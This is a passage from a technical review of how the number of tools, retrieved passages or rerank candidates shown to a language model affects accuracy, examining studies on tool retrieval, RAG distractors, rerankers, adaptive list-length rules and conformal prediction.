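The last row of the table above shows the most common reason for listing everything. With embedding search, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose all the way from 5 tools to 128, because the shorter lists so often left out the right one. Any retriever has to clear the same bar:

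```
a shortlist wins if   recall × selection accuracy on the shortlist  >  accuracy with every tool listed
```

Because selection accuracy can't exceed 100%, a shortlist can help only if its recall is higher than the model's accuracy when shown every tool. A retriever with 80% recall can help a model that picks correctly from the full list 60% of the time, but it will lower the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time. Alibaba's hybrid search, with 98.2% recall, could help the more accurate model, but its embedding search, with 83.1%, could not.

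On this reasoning, showing the full list should work better more often as models improve. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 did no worse with 128 tools than with 8. For a model like that, a retriever can save time and money on a catalogue of this size, but it can barely improve accuracy and can easily reduce it.

In a test on banking tasks, retrieval did worse than listing every tool. With all 103 tools listed, GPT-5.4 chose correctly on about 55% of steps and Grok-4 on about 58%. With 10 tools retrieved by TRACER, the figures were 46.8% and 42.7%. Two general-purpose tools accounted for half of all calls in these tasks. Agents used tools such as the knowledge-base search at many different points, so the previous calls did not predict well when they would be needed. TRACER also found no matching sequence on 43% of steps, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only about 11% of those.

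Kher and colleagues then added three widely used tools to every list. This raised GPT-5.4's score to 52.6% and Grok-4's to 55.7%, but both still scored lower than with the full list of 103 tools. GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Large 3 scored about three to four points higher with the shortlist than with the full list. Models that scored higher with the full list benefited less from a shorter one.

GPT-5.4's overall scores hide large differences between kinds of call:

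| Kind of call | Up to 13 tools | All 103 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a sensitive tool before using it | 24.6% | 14.8% |
| Searching files | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| Searching the knowledge base | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Changing a record | 73.0% | 86.7% |
| Verification | 72.1% | 94.1% |
| Reading a record | 38.6% | 72.1% |

The shortlist helped with the unlocking step, which GPT-5.4 tended to skip when the sensitive tool was in its list. It hurt accuracy on calls that the model usually got right with the full list, such as reading a record, probably because the retriever often left out the right tool. On balance, the full list led by about two points.

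The full list might not have beaten a shortlist of 20 or 30 tools. The banking test stopped at 10 retrieved tools plus the three fixed ones, and GPT-5.4's score was still rising, from 50.4% with 3 retrieved tools to 51.6% with 5 and 52.6% with 10.

Kher and colleagues report that TRACER beats the full list in 21 of 24 combinations of model and test when the version with three fixed tools is included. Without the fixed tools, it wins 19, losing on banking with all four models and on the largest retail and telecom test with Grok-4. When TRACER looked only at the last two calls instead of the whole sequence, Grok-4 scored 61.2% on that retail and telecom test with 10 tools, slightly more than with the full list.

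### A recommendation of three tools that no model tested

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured only the retriever. They ran an embedding search for 140 requests over 121 tools from five MCP servers and compared the results with the tools they had labelled as relevant. They recommend listing three tools and conclude that shorter lists make a model call tools more accurately. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because they report no results for a model choosing from the retrieved lists or the full list.

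Their evidence that shorter lists help is a precision of 92.1% when one tool is retrieved, so the top-ranked tool was usually relevant. Zhang points out that such scores measure how a retriever performs on a set of labelled requests, and that an agent's success has to be tested separately.

The choice of three tools is based on the retriever's F1 score, which balances precision (the share of listed tools that are relevant) against recall (the share of relevant tools that are listed). F1 was 46.9% with one tool, 58.4% with three and 40.9% with ten. But F1 tends to peak when the list is about as long as the number of relevant tools, and the reported precision and recall imply that each request had about 2.9 relevant tools. If the labels had marked six tools per request as relevant, a longer list would probably have had the best F1, regardless of how many tools a model could handle. The same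 results could equally support listing ten tools, since recall rose from 59.6% with three to 90.6% with ten.

Some of the numbers also conflict. With one tool listed, precision and hit rate (the share of requests with at least one relevant tool on the list) must be equal, but Mudunuri and colleagues report a precision of 92.1% and a hit rate of 85.0%. They also report that the search removed 99.6% of the tokens used by tool definitions at every list length. Listing 10 of 121 tools should remove only about 92%, unless those ten have very short definitions.

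### The best length in each test

The table shows the best length that each experiment tried. Where it names the full list, no shortlist in that test did better.

| Test | Retriever | Model | Best length | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: 3,616 cloud tools | Hybrid search | Probably Qwen3.6-Plus | 15 (81.4%) | 50 (80.0%) |
| Dai and colleagues: over 16,000 APIs | Embedding search, up to eight times | Qwen3-4B, trained with ToolSearcher | 20 per search (F1 0.540) | 5 per search (F1 0.531) |
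| Kher and colleagues: 128 retail and telecom tools, single steps | TRACER | GPT-5.4 | 5 (61.9%) | All 128 (57%) |
| The same tools, single steps | Embedding search | GPT-5.4 | All 128 (57%) | 30 (50.0%) |
| The same tools, whole turns | TRACER | GPT-5.4 | 30 (58.3%) | All 128 (58.2%) |
| 128 BFCL functions, single steps | TRACER | GPT-5.4 | 30 (69.6%) | 5 (68.4%) |
| 103 banking tools, single steps | TRACER with three fixed tools | GPT-5.4 | All 103 (55%) | 10 (52.6%) |
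| The same banking tools | TRACER with three fixed tools | GPT-5.4-mini | 5 (53.4%) | All 103 (49%) |

Several of these best lengths are barely better than the alternatives. Thirty tools and the full list score almost the same on whole turns, and 5 and 20 results per search differ by less than 0.01 in F1. When scores are this close, the shorter list is usually the better choice because it uses fewer tokens.

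The large differences come mainly from the retriever. On the same steps and the same tools, GPT-5.4 did best with 5 tools when the retriever was TRACER and with all 128 when it was an embedding search. The catalogue matters almost as much. With five tools from the same embedding search, GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% on the retail and telecom set and 56.4% on the BFCL set, although both sets have 128 tools. The BFCL functions cover subjects as different as file systems, vehicles and share trading, so their descriptions are easier to tell apart.

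The best list length can also depend on how users write their requests. In one set of real requests at Alibaba, many of which were little more than an ID, the top 15 tools included the right one only 80.8% of the time. Li and colleagues raised this to 99.7% by having a model rewrite each request before the search, using rules about what each kind of ID refers to. A list longer than 15 might have been worthwhile before the rewriting, but afterwards it could have raised recall by at most 0.3 points.

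All of these tests except the one on whole turns also score one decision at a time or a single set of tools. A list of 15 tools that nearly always includes the one a user asks for may still lack the tools that must run before it, as Li and colleagues found for cloud tasks.

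## Evidence from retrieved passages and worked examples

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves text for a language model instead of tools. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and the system puts the top k passages in the prompt for the model to use in writing an answer. Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing how many tools to show.

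Experiments on RAG usually score every question at every list length, which avoids the composition effect. A fall in accuracy as the list grows is therefore evidence that the extra passages did harm.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Jin, Yoon and colleagues, in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), gave four models more and more passages for the same search questions. They retrieved the passages with either BM25 or the embedding model e5. The top 40 passages included a relevant one for 73% of questions with BM25 and 90% with e5.

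As more passages were retrieved with e5, accuracy rose at first for all four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped only slightly. The decline was larger with e5, the better retriever, perhaps because it finds most of the relevant passages early and the wrong passages it adds are more convincing.

A second experiment tested the effect of wrong passages directly. Each prompt contained one passage with the correct answer and a varying number of wrong passages, which came from e5, BM25, another embedding model or a random draw. Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew, and passages from stronger retrievers lowered it more. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. As with tools, testing a model with random padding can overstate its ability to ignore distractors.

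Jin and colleagues also cite the gap between recall and accuracy as evidence of harm, since models often failed even when a relevant passage was in the prompt. This argument is weaker because a model may fail on a difficult question even if the relevant passage is the only one it sees.

*LongRAG* (2024) found a similar decline with short passages. Retrieving 200 of them raised recall to 91%, but answer quality fell significantly. When the retriever instead returned one to eight much longer pieces of text, answer quality rose or levelled off as the number grew. The decline may therefore have had more to do with the number of separate sources than with the amount of text.

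### More documents in the same amount of text

In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), Levy, Mazor and colleagues varied the number of paragraphs in a prompt while keeping its length the same. They started with 2,417 questions, each with 20 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two to four of the paragraphs contained the facts needed for the answer, and the rest covered related subjects. The researchers then removed some of the related paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles. The needed facts stayed in about the same place in the prompt.

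Larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored up to 10% lower with more documents. The smaller versions' scores dropped less, and Qwen2 did about equally well however many documents it was given. For some models, then, related documents cause problems that prompt length can't explain.

When Levy and colleagues used random paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better as the number of documents grew. Random text seems unlikely to help a model answer questions. If the prompt length stayed fixed here too, each random paragraph replaced some of the extra text from the articles that contained the answer. That text was on the same subject as the question, so it may have been more confusing than random text.

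### Wrong passages near the top of the ranking

The theory predicted that the most misleading distractor tools would tend to come early in a retrieved list. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found this pattern for passages. They showed a model a question and one irrelevant passage, told it to answer only if the passage contained the answer, and measured the probability that it would answer anyway. For example, a passage about the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son might lead a model to give the wrong date for Lincoln's own birth.

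In models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than lower-ranked ones. Adding a second ranking step made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Apparently, the irrelevant passages that a better search system still ranks highly are also more likely to mislead the model that reads them.

This measurement used one passage at a time, but Amiraz and colleagues also report that the more distracting passages did more harm when the prompt included the right passage. Training can reduce the problem. A model they trained on highly distracting passages was up to 7.5% more accurate than models trained on conventional RAG data.

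### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models can benefit from far more passages, at least when a question requires several facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. The retriever gave the models 4 to 200 passages of 256 tokens each.

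| Passages | Questions with every needed fact retrieved | GPT-5 accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accuracy | Gemini 3 Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

No model did worse at any step up in the number of passages. With only 50 questions, a difference of two or four points means little, but the gains between 4 and 200 passages were much larger, at 20 to 44 points. In a separate test with 200 questions, going from 10 passages to 200 raised GLM-5.2's accuracy from 53.0% to 72.5% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 47.5% to 67.5%. Distractors may have caused some errors, but the additional facts prevented more errors than the distractors caused.

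The results differed when the models also had to cite the lines that supported their answers. GPT-5 answered correctly with complete citations on 34% of questions when given 4 passages and 22% when given 200. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their sources in long prompts. However, the decline may come from a stricter citation requirement. The scoring ignored any needed fact that the retriever had missed, so a model given more passages often had to cite more lines. Because missed facts didn't count, GPT-5 could score 34% with 4 passages even though the retriever had found every needed fact for only 14% of questions.

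Other models stop improving much sooner. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested eight models on 17 cybersecurity scenarios and scored how much of the correct information their answers recovered. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39% with one passage and 94% with either 7 or 14. GPT-5.2 scored 46% with one passage, 68% with 7 and 64% with 14. That last drop could be because 14 passages exceeded the GPT models' context limits in the largest scenario. Llama 3.1 70B also scored three points lower with 14 passages than with 7.

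The effect can also depend on the task. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025), increasing the number of passages from 5 to 50 raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash by more than ten points on some tasks and lowered it by more than ten on others. The decline that Jin and colleagues observed in 2024 therefore still occurred in the next generation of Gemini models.

### Ten retrieved posts or a hundred

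Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *The 99% Success Paradox* that a model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when it received 100 retrieved items instead of 10. The measurement was their own and involved neither tools nor ordinary question answering. They work at Meta, and some of them also wrote the study of 370 pooled functions.

The items were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 11,314 messages from twenty online discussion groups. The researchers made search queries from the posts' subject lines and turned each query into a multiple-choice classification question. They retrieved posts with BM25 or SPLADE, a neural method that also represents text by weighted words, and gave the posts to an unnamed model.

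| Retriever | Accuracy with 10 posts | Accuracy with 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 66% | 50% |
| SPLADE | 68% | 58% |

Each percentage comes from 50 queries, so the two losses amount to eight and five more wrong answers. If the researchers drew a new sample of queries for each test, the margin of error on each loss is about 19 points, larger than either loss. Using the same queries throughout would make the comparison more precise, but they don't say whether they did.

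The experiment also can't show why accuracy fell. The longer list had ten times as much text and probably a larger share of posts from the wrong groups. Repantis and colleagues connect the fall to Bits-over-Random, their measure of how far a retriever outperforms chance. They counted a search as successful if it found at least one post from the same group as the query. A random selection of 100 posts would include one about 99% of the time, so success by this standard is weak evidence that the retrieved posts were useful.

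The same argument extends to an agent with 58 tools, of which four suit the task. If the agent sees all 58, the retriever has no advantage over chance, because any method that lists every tool will include a suitable one. The model won't necessarily choose at random, though. Claude Opus 5.5 performed well with 128 tools listed.

### Worked examples and the labels they suggest

The 20 Newsgroups test may also have involved worked examples, which are sample requests with correct answers that a developer puts in the prompt to show the model what to do. Repantis and colleagues don't say whether each retrieved post came with the name of its group. If it did, the posts were worked examples of the classification task; otherwise, they were only loosely related text.

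Worked examples differ from tools because the model doesn't have to choose one. Ten examples of how to sort customer complaints can all help the model sort a new one, even if none matches it exactly. In principle, more examples should keep helping as long as they show something new, such as a rare category or the boundary between two similar ones. Near-copies of earlier examples would add little, and wrongly labelled ones could do harm.

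Retrieved examples are more like tools when a task has many possible labels and the prompt doesn't list them all, because the examples then also suggest which labels to consider. Suppose a bank sorts messages into 80 categories and retrieves ten past messages as examples. If none of the ten has the right label, the model may not know that the label exists, just as it can't call a tool that is missing from its list. Retrieving 50 examples would probably include the right label more often, but also more wrong ones.

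An experiment could separate these effects by listing all 80 labels in every prompt and varying only the number of examples. Any improvement from adding examples would then have to come from what they show about the task, since every label would already be in the prompt.

### Rerankers that score one document at a time

A reranker is a slower model that re-sorts a retriever's top results. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, scores each document separately by reading it together with the query. Adding candidates doesn't lengthen its inputs, so if it does worse with more candidates, the reason can't be a long prompt or attention spread too thinly.

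Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues found such a decline in *Drowning in Documents* (2024). They tested rerankers on eight collections, including company documents and scientific papers, and increased the number of candidates from 10 to 5,000. Rerankers usually improved the top ten results when sorting fewer than 100 candidates. With more candidates, recall in the top ten often fell, and with thousands it was frequently lower than in the embedding search's original ranking.

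Reranking produced some very strange mistakes. For a query about how a molecule binds to two related ion channels, the embedding search ranked a relevant paper first and a trial of exercise for older people 3,646th. After reranking, the exercise trial was third and the relevant paper was 35th.

The earlier formula for random rivals helps explain how rare mistakes like this can add up. Suppose each irrelevant document has a 1 in 500 chance of outscoring the right one. Among 100 candidates, the right document will almost certainly stay in the top ten. Among 5,000, about ten irrelevant documents will outscore it on average, pushing it out of the top ten roughly half the time. If only the top result counted, as when a system must pick a single tool, the right one would be outscored about 18% of the time even with 100 candidates.

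Jacob and colleagues suspect that rerankers see too few irrelevant documents in training. In one case they cite, developers trained a reranker with 4 random wrong documents per query but trained the matching embedding model with 16,384. Seeing too few could also explain why seemingly random documents fooled the rerankers, while language models reading passages had more trouble with plausible ones.

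When BM25 supplied the candidates from company documents, though, reranking more of them kept improving the results. BM25 had done only about half as well as the embedding searches on those collections, so the rerankers had much more room to improve the results. GPT-4o-mini did better than the ordinary rerankers and held up better as the number of candidates grew to 1,000. It compared 20 documents at a time in one prompt, which may have helped it identify irrelevant ones, but it was also a different kind of model with different training, which could also explain its better results.

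Jacob and colleagues softened their conclusion in a 2025 revision, which describes a gradual decline that can eventually make results worse than before. Later studies, most of which stop at 100 candidates, have found mixed results:

- In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily. Its score for placing relevant documents near the top rose from 33 with 10 candidates to 40 with 100.
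- *RidgeRank* (2026) tested rerankers on images of documents. One version of its own method rose from 63.7 with 5 candidates to 70.2 with 100, while another peaked at 71.1 with about 20. The small Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B stayed between 60.3 and 62.6, compared with 60.9 for the retriever alone.
- A small reranker called MiniLM did worse with 100 candidates than with 10 in *BRIGHT+* (2025).
- *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested a reranker that reads all the documents together. The quality of the final answers stopped improving, and sometimes fell, beyond 30 documents on one test and 40 on another.
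- *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) found no clear difference between 50 and 100 candidates. The longer list added only eight known matches between a query and a relevant document, while the work and cost roughly doubled.

The best number of candidates can also vary between queries for the same reranker. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reranked up to 1,000 BM25 results for each of 1,000 web searches. Reranking more candidates generally improved the results for "who sings the song 8675 jenny", but not for a search about the location of a county fair.

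Using the best number of candidates for each query, instead of always using 1,000, would have raised the quality of the top ten by more than 7% and cut the average number of candidates reranked to a fifth. Huo and colleagues chose each query's number after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper limit. GPT-4o-mini produced their relevance labels, and picking the best score for each query would also favor any label errors that happened to raise it.

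### How far the comparison with tools holds

A model can combine facts from several passages, but each tool call selects only one tool. Another passage may add a missing fact when a question draws on three articles, but more tool definitions help little once the list includes the one tool a request needs. The steady gains up to 200 news passages therefore don't justify listing 200 tools for such requests. They are more relevant to tasks that need several tools, because a longer list is more likely to include them all.

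Leaving out the right item also tends to matter more for tools than for passages, because a model can't call a tool that is missing from the list. Several passages may contain the same fact, and a model can sometimes answer without any of them. GPT-5 answered 58% of the news questions correctly with four passages, although the retriever had found every needed fact for only 14%.

Reranking is closer to tool selection in one respect, because it involves identifying the best option. But rerankers score each option separately, and agents do not. The decline with thousands of documents is most relevant to systems that rerank tools before showing them to the agent. Designers of these systems have to choose how many tools to rerank as well as how many to list. They might rerank 100 and list only five, and a poor choice of how many to rerank could leave the right tool out of a list of any sensible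 length.

The finding that applies most directly to tools is that a better retriever can supply more misleading distractors. Laddha and colleagues and Li and colleagues saw selection accuracy fall with better retrievers, but harder requests could also have caused the drop. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the right passage in every prompt and changing only the source of the wrong ones. The same design would work for tools. Every list would contain the right tool and 14 distractors, which BM25 would choose in one condition and hybrid search in the other.

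## Setting the length of the list for each request

Requests need lists of different lengths, so a fixed length is a compromise. When Repantis and colleagues ranked their 370 pooled functions with BM25 for 120 test requests, the right function came first for 78 requests, second to fifth for 23 and lower for 19. A list of five would show four functions that aren't needed for each of the 78 requests where the right one came first, and would leave out the right one for the 19 where it ranked below fifth.

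A rule that sets the length for each request could do better on both groups, but it has to estimate how far down the ranking the right tool is without knowing which tool is right. A fair test would compare it with lists of a fixed length equal to the rule's average, because longer lists will include the right tool more often.

### Cutting the list by score

The simplest rule lists every tool whose retrieval score passes a fixed threshold. But scores from different requests aren't comparable. With BM25, mediocre matches for a long request can pass a threshold that the right tool for a three-word request misses. *MagicSelector* (HONOR Agentic Search Team, 2026), which describes a tool retriever for phone assistants, points out that when a user asks for several things at once, each needed tool matches only part of the request, so a threshold may remove them all.

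Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, instead cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. Suppose the top five scores for the triangular sail are 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.58 and 0.55. The gaps are 0.02, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.03, so the rule cuts after the third tool. They then add the next five items as a safety margin. They also ignore gaps in the bottom tenth of the ranking, where a cut would keep almost everything. They designed the rule for passages, and the margin is awkward for tools because the list always has at least six.

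The rule works best when there is one clear gap. Simple factual questions usually had one, but questions that drew on many facts had several gaps scattered through the ranking. For those questions, Taguchi and colleagues varied the relevant part of 100,000 tokens of text from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The gap rule found 66% to 76% of the relevant text at every level. A fixed budget of 25,000 tokens found 78% when little of the text was relevant and 40% when half of it was. A fixed budget of 50,000 tokens found more than the gap rule at every level, so the rule's main benefit was a shorter prompt.

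*MagicSelector* adds a second signal. It compares each tool in the ranking with the next and finds the point where their descriptions suddenly become less alike. The list ends there or at the largest score gap, whichever is further down. On ToolBench, completeness rose from 87.3% with ten tools to 89.4% with an average of 8.2. On ToolRet and on HONOR's own set of phone tools, it rose by just over a point, but the lists were longer, averaging 12.4 and 11.7 tools. A fixed list of 12 might have gained as much. These figures measure only the retriever, so they don't show whether a model chose better.

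A system can also set the length by what the request asks for, instead of by scores. In *PTR*, Gao and Zhang (2024) start with a set of tools that served a similar earlier request. A language model removes the tools that the new request doesn't need and names the parts of the request that remain unsolved, and the system then searches for one tool for each part. Someone still has to decide what the right length was. GPT-4o accepted the labelled tools as an exact fit for only 61.3% of requests in Gao and Zhang's own test set, and for 6.3% in an older one called ToolLens.

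### Bits-over-Random

Repantis and colleagues calculate Bits-over-Random, their measure of a retriever's advantage over chance, as follows:

```
Bits-over-Random = log2(observed success / chance success)

chance success = k / N   (one right tool, k tools listed out of N)
```

Observed success is recall at k when each request has one right tool. With five functions listed out of 370, BM25 included the right one for 84.2% of requests. A random five would include it 5/370 of the time, or 1.35%. The ratio is about 62, and log2 of 62 is 6.0 bits. Each bit represents a doubling of the advantage over chance. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

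| Functions listed | Right one listed | By chance | Bits-over-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 0.27% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 1.35% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 90.8% | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| 370 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When the list grows from k1 to k2 tools and recall goes from P1 to P2, the logarithm splits the change into two parts:

```
change in bits = log2(P2 / P1) − log2(k2 / k1)
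```

Once recall has levelled off, P2 equals P1 and the first part is zero. Doubling the list then makes the second part log2(2), so the score falls by one bit. Going from 5 functions to 20 doubles the list twice, but the score in the table falls by 1.9 bits instead of 2 because recall still rose slightly. The score stays steady only if recall doubles whenever the list does, which is impossible once recall exceeds 50%.

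The formula doesn't take the model into account, so the score falls just as far for a model that never picks a wrong tool as for one that guesses. This decline is therefore not evidence that long lists confuse models. The score is highest with one function listed, although that list lacks the right function for 35% of requests. It would also rise by one bit if a developer added 370 irrelevant functions to the catalogue and none of them ever reached the list, even though the model would see the same prompt as before. A user wants the right tool called and doesn't care how badly a random list would have done.

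The measure is more useful for identifying tests that a random list would pass, like the one with 100 newsgroup posts. Repantis and colleagues advise against lengthening the list once the best possible score drops below about 0.1 bits. But a test that a random list can pass is a reason to use a stricter test, such as whether the list included every needed tool, and not in itself a reason to shorten the list.

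### A stopping rule trained on the measure

Repantis and colleagues also used the measure to train a small program that sets where each list ends. The program goes down the ranking one tool at a time, using the scores so far, the current length of the list (k) and the size of the catalogue (N) to decide whether to stop or add the next tool. Its reward is log2(N/k) bits if the right tool is on the list when it stops, and zero otherwise. With 370 functions, the reward for a list that includes the right tool is 8.5 bits at a length of one, 6.2 at five and 2.9 at 50.

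This reward favours short lists even when longer ones would serve users better. On the 120 requests, always listing one function would give an average reward of 5.5 bits per request, and always listing five would give 5.2. A list of ten that never missed the right function would give slightly less than the list of five, even though it would raise recall from 84% to 100%. Training also applies a small penalty for each extra tool, which pushes the program further towards short lists.

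The program still did well in one test, with BM25 and the 370 functions. Its lists averaged 7.4 functions and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 87.5% for fixed lists of 20 and 90.8% for fixed lists of 50. Setting the length per request clearly helped here, but Bits-over-Random may have contributed little. A program trained with a constant reward for success, reduced for each extra step, reached 88.9% with lists averaging 6.4 functions, and the difference between the two programs is within the variation between training runs.

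With a better retriever, the program stopped too soon. Embedding search put the right function in the top five for 97.5% of requests, but the program listed only 1.4 functions on average and included the right one for 85.0%. On ToolBench, where it chose from 50 candidates per request, it listed 4.4 tools on average and had a recall of 61.9%, against 64.7% for a fixed list of five. Compared with the fixed list, it gained about 13 of the 76 right tools ranked 6th to 20th but lost about 30 of the 116 ranked 2nd to 5th.

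The program failed most obviously with a weak retriever. On MetaTool requests with 100 candidates each, BM25 ranked the right tool first only 33% of the time. The program listed 80.7 tools on average and included the right one for 96.2% of requests, while a random list of that length would include it for about 81%. With embedding search on the same data, the program listed 2.3 tools on average. Repantis and colleagues explain that BM25's scores did not reliably indicate where to end the list.

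That can't be the whole explanation, because the program also scored badly on the reward it was trained to maximize. Always stopping after one tool would have earned about 2.2 bits per request, while finding the right tool in a list of 81 earns only 0.3. Repantis and colleagues also changed the training settings for BM25 on MetaTool, removing the discount that cut the reward by 5% with each step in the other tests. With that discount, a reward collected after 80 tools would have kept less than 2% of its value. The long lists may therefore be partly a training failure, and a rerun with the usual discount would help show how much the weak retriever contributed.

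### What Claude chose from the shorter lists

To test whether shorter lists help a model choose, Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the BM25 lists for the same 120 requests and required it to pick one function. They retrained the stopping program for this test, and its lists averaged 2.2 functions. The counts can be reconstructed from the published percentages, and those for the program are averages over three training runs, rounded to whole requests.

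| | One function | Set per request | Five functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right picks, right function ranked first (78 requests) | 78 | 75 | 74 |
| Right picks, ranked second to fifth (23 requests) | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Right picks, ranked lower (19 requests) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right function listed | 78 | 92 | 101 |
| Selection accuracy | 100% | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 65.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

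Lengthening the list from one function to five lost 4 right picks and gained 14. Selection accuracy fell by 12.9 points, but the composition effect would have lowered it by 8.9 points even if Claude had kept all 78 of its original right picks. The other four points come from the 4 requests that Claude got right with one function and wrong with five. These losses don't show that five functions are too many. Claude had to pick the only function on the one-item list, so it couldn't make a mistake there, and some of the losses might have appeared with just two functions to choose from.

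Repantis and colleagues emphasize that selection accuracy was higher with the lists the program set for each request than with a fixed list of five, 93.1% against 87.1%. But these figures cover different requests, because the program's shorter lists left out the right function for nine requests where the fixed list included it. On the 23 requests whose right function ranked second to fifth, selection accuracy was 76.8% with the program and 60.9% with the fixed list, yet Claude got 11 of the 23 right with the program and 14 with the fixed list.

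Overall, the fixed list was ahead by two requests, too small a difference to rank the methods. The program's lists were less than half as long, which saves about 560 tokens per request at 200 tokens per function. It is unclear whether that saving required a trained program, because Repantis and colleagues didn't give Claude a fixed list of two or three functions.

They repeated the test with embedding search, and selection accuracy was again higher with the program, at 96.1% against 84.6%. The percentages imply that Claude picked the right function 99 times out of 120 when shown five functions and 93 times when shown one. The paper gives no end-to-end figure for the program in this test. If the program's lists included the right function 85.0% of the time, as in the earlier test of the retriever, end-to-end accuracy would be about 82%, almost the same as with five functions.

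### Lists with a coverage guarantee

Unlike these rules, conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into sets of candidates, lets a developer decide in advance how often the list may leave out the right tool. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) used it to shorten lists of answers and tools while aiming to keep the right one 95% of the time. Statisticians call this percentage coverage, and it equals recall when a request has one right tool.

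The method needs a calibration set of requests whose right tools are known. Suppose the set has 99 requests. The developer records the right tool's score for each request and uses the fifth lowest score as the threshold. For a new request, the system lists every tool that scores at or above the threshold. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its right tool's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score is below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the list includes the right tool with a probability of at least 95%.

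This is still a score threshold, but its error rate is known. The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones, though poor scores produce very long lists. It can also apply to a list of fixed length. *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* (2024) notes that a developer can calibrate the number of items instead of the score, for instance by choosing the k that covers 95% of the calibration requests. The guarantee alone is therefore not a reason to vary the length.

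The 95% is also an average over all requests, and the rate can be much lower for some kinds of request. When Vishwakarma and colleagues shortened the answer lists of exam questions with 15 options for the small model Gemma 2 9B, the right answer stayed on the list 94.6% of the time overall, but only 69% of the time when the list was cut to two. The shortest lists were among the least reliable, even though their scores seemed the most decisive. The guarantee also stops holding if users start asking for different things or the catalogue changes, unless the developer calibrates again.

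Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the effect on tool choice with requests from ToolAlpaca, a set of simulated tool-use tasks. Each small model first gave a probability to every tool on the list. The system removed the tools below the threshold and asked the model again. With 15 tools at the start, the results were:

| Model | Average tools left | Accuracy with all 15 | Accuracy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
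| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1.7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 | 88.0% | 88.6% |

These are end-to-end figures on the same requests, and every removal of the right tool counts as an error, so the composition effect can't explain the gains. The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Phi-3. All three models gained between 1.9 and 3.5 points when starting from ten tools, but none changed significantly when starting from four.

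Some of the improvement may come from the models getting a second attempt, not from the shorter list. If the cut left one tool, the model's original answer stood, so the gains came from requests with at least two tools left. On requests that the cut reduced to three tools, for example, Llama's accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. Asking again with all 15 tools would show how much a second attempt helps by itself. In a separate test, Vishwakarma and colleagues removed wrong answers at random from questions with 15 options, and the accuracy of three models rose almost every time. Fewer options probably help models of this size, but newer models that already choose well from long lists have much less to gain.

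Coverage of 95% may not be the best target. When Vishwakarma and colleagues required nearly perfect coverage, the cut removed too few tools to help. As they relaxed the target, accuracy rose, then fell because the lists too often omitted the right tool. A developer can choose the target by testing end-to-end accuracy, as with a fixed k.

Asking the model twice doesn't save tokens, since it reads the full list the first time. A cheaper scorer can do the cutting instead. Vishwakarma and colleagues tried this on 200 questions about databases, where GPT-4 needed descriptions of the relevant tables to write a query:

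| Tables shown | Average number | All needed tables shown | Correct queries | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3 | 100% | 32.0% | $7.10 |
| Those above a similarity threshold, up to ten | 6.4 | 88% | 29.5% | $6.63 |
| Conformal cut | 2.7 | 92% | 32.5% | $3.89 |

The conformal cut lowered the cost by 45% and answered only one more question correctly than showing every table did. It probably beat the plain threshold largely because its scores were better. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained its scorer on 3,412 examples, while the plain threshold used a general-purpose embedding model.

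A variant of the method adapts the list more directly to each request. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) converts the retriever's scores into shares that add up to one, then adds passages from the top until their combined share reaches a calibrated threshold. The list is therefore longer when many passages have similar scores than when one dominates. The paper applies this to a small model that searches Wikipedia in several rounds, with a coverage target of 80%. Averaged over seven sets of questions, 46.4% of its answers were exactly correct, compared with 40.0% for an earlier system.

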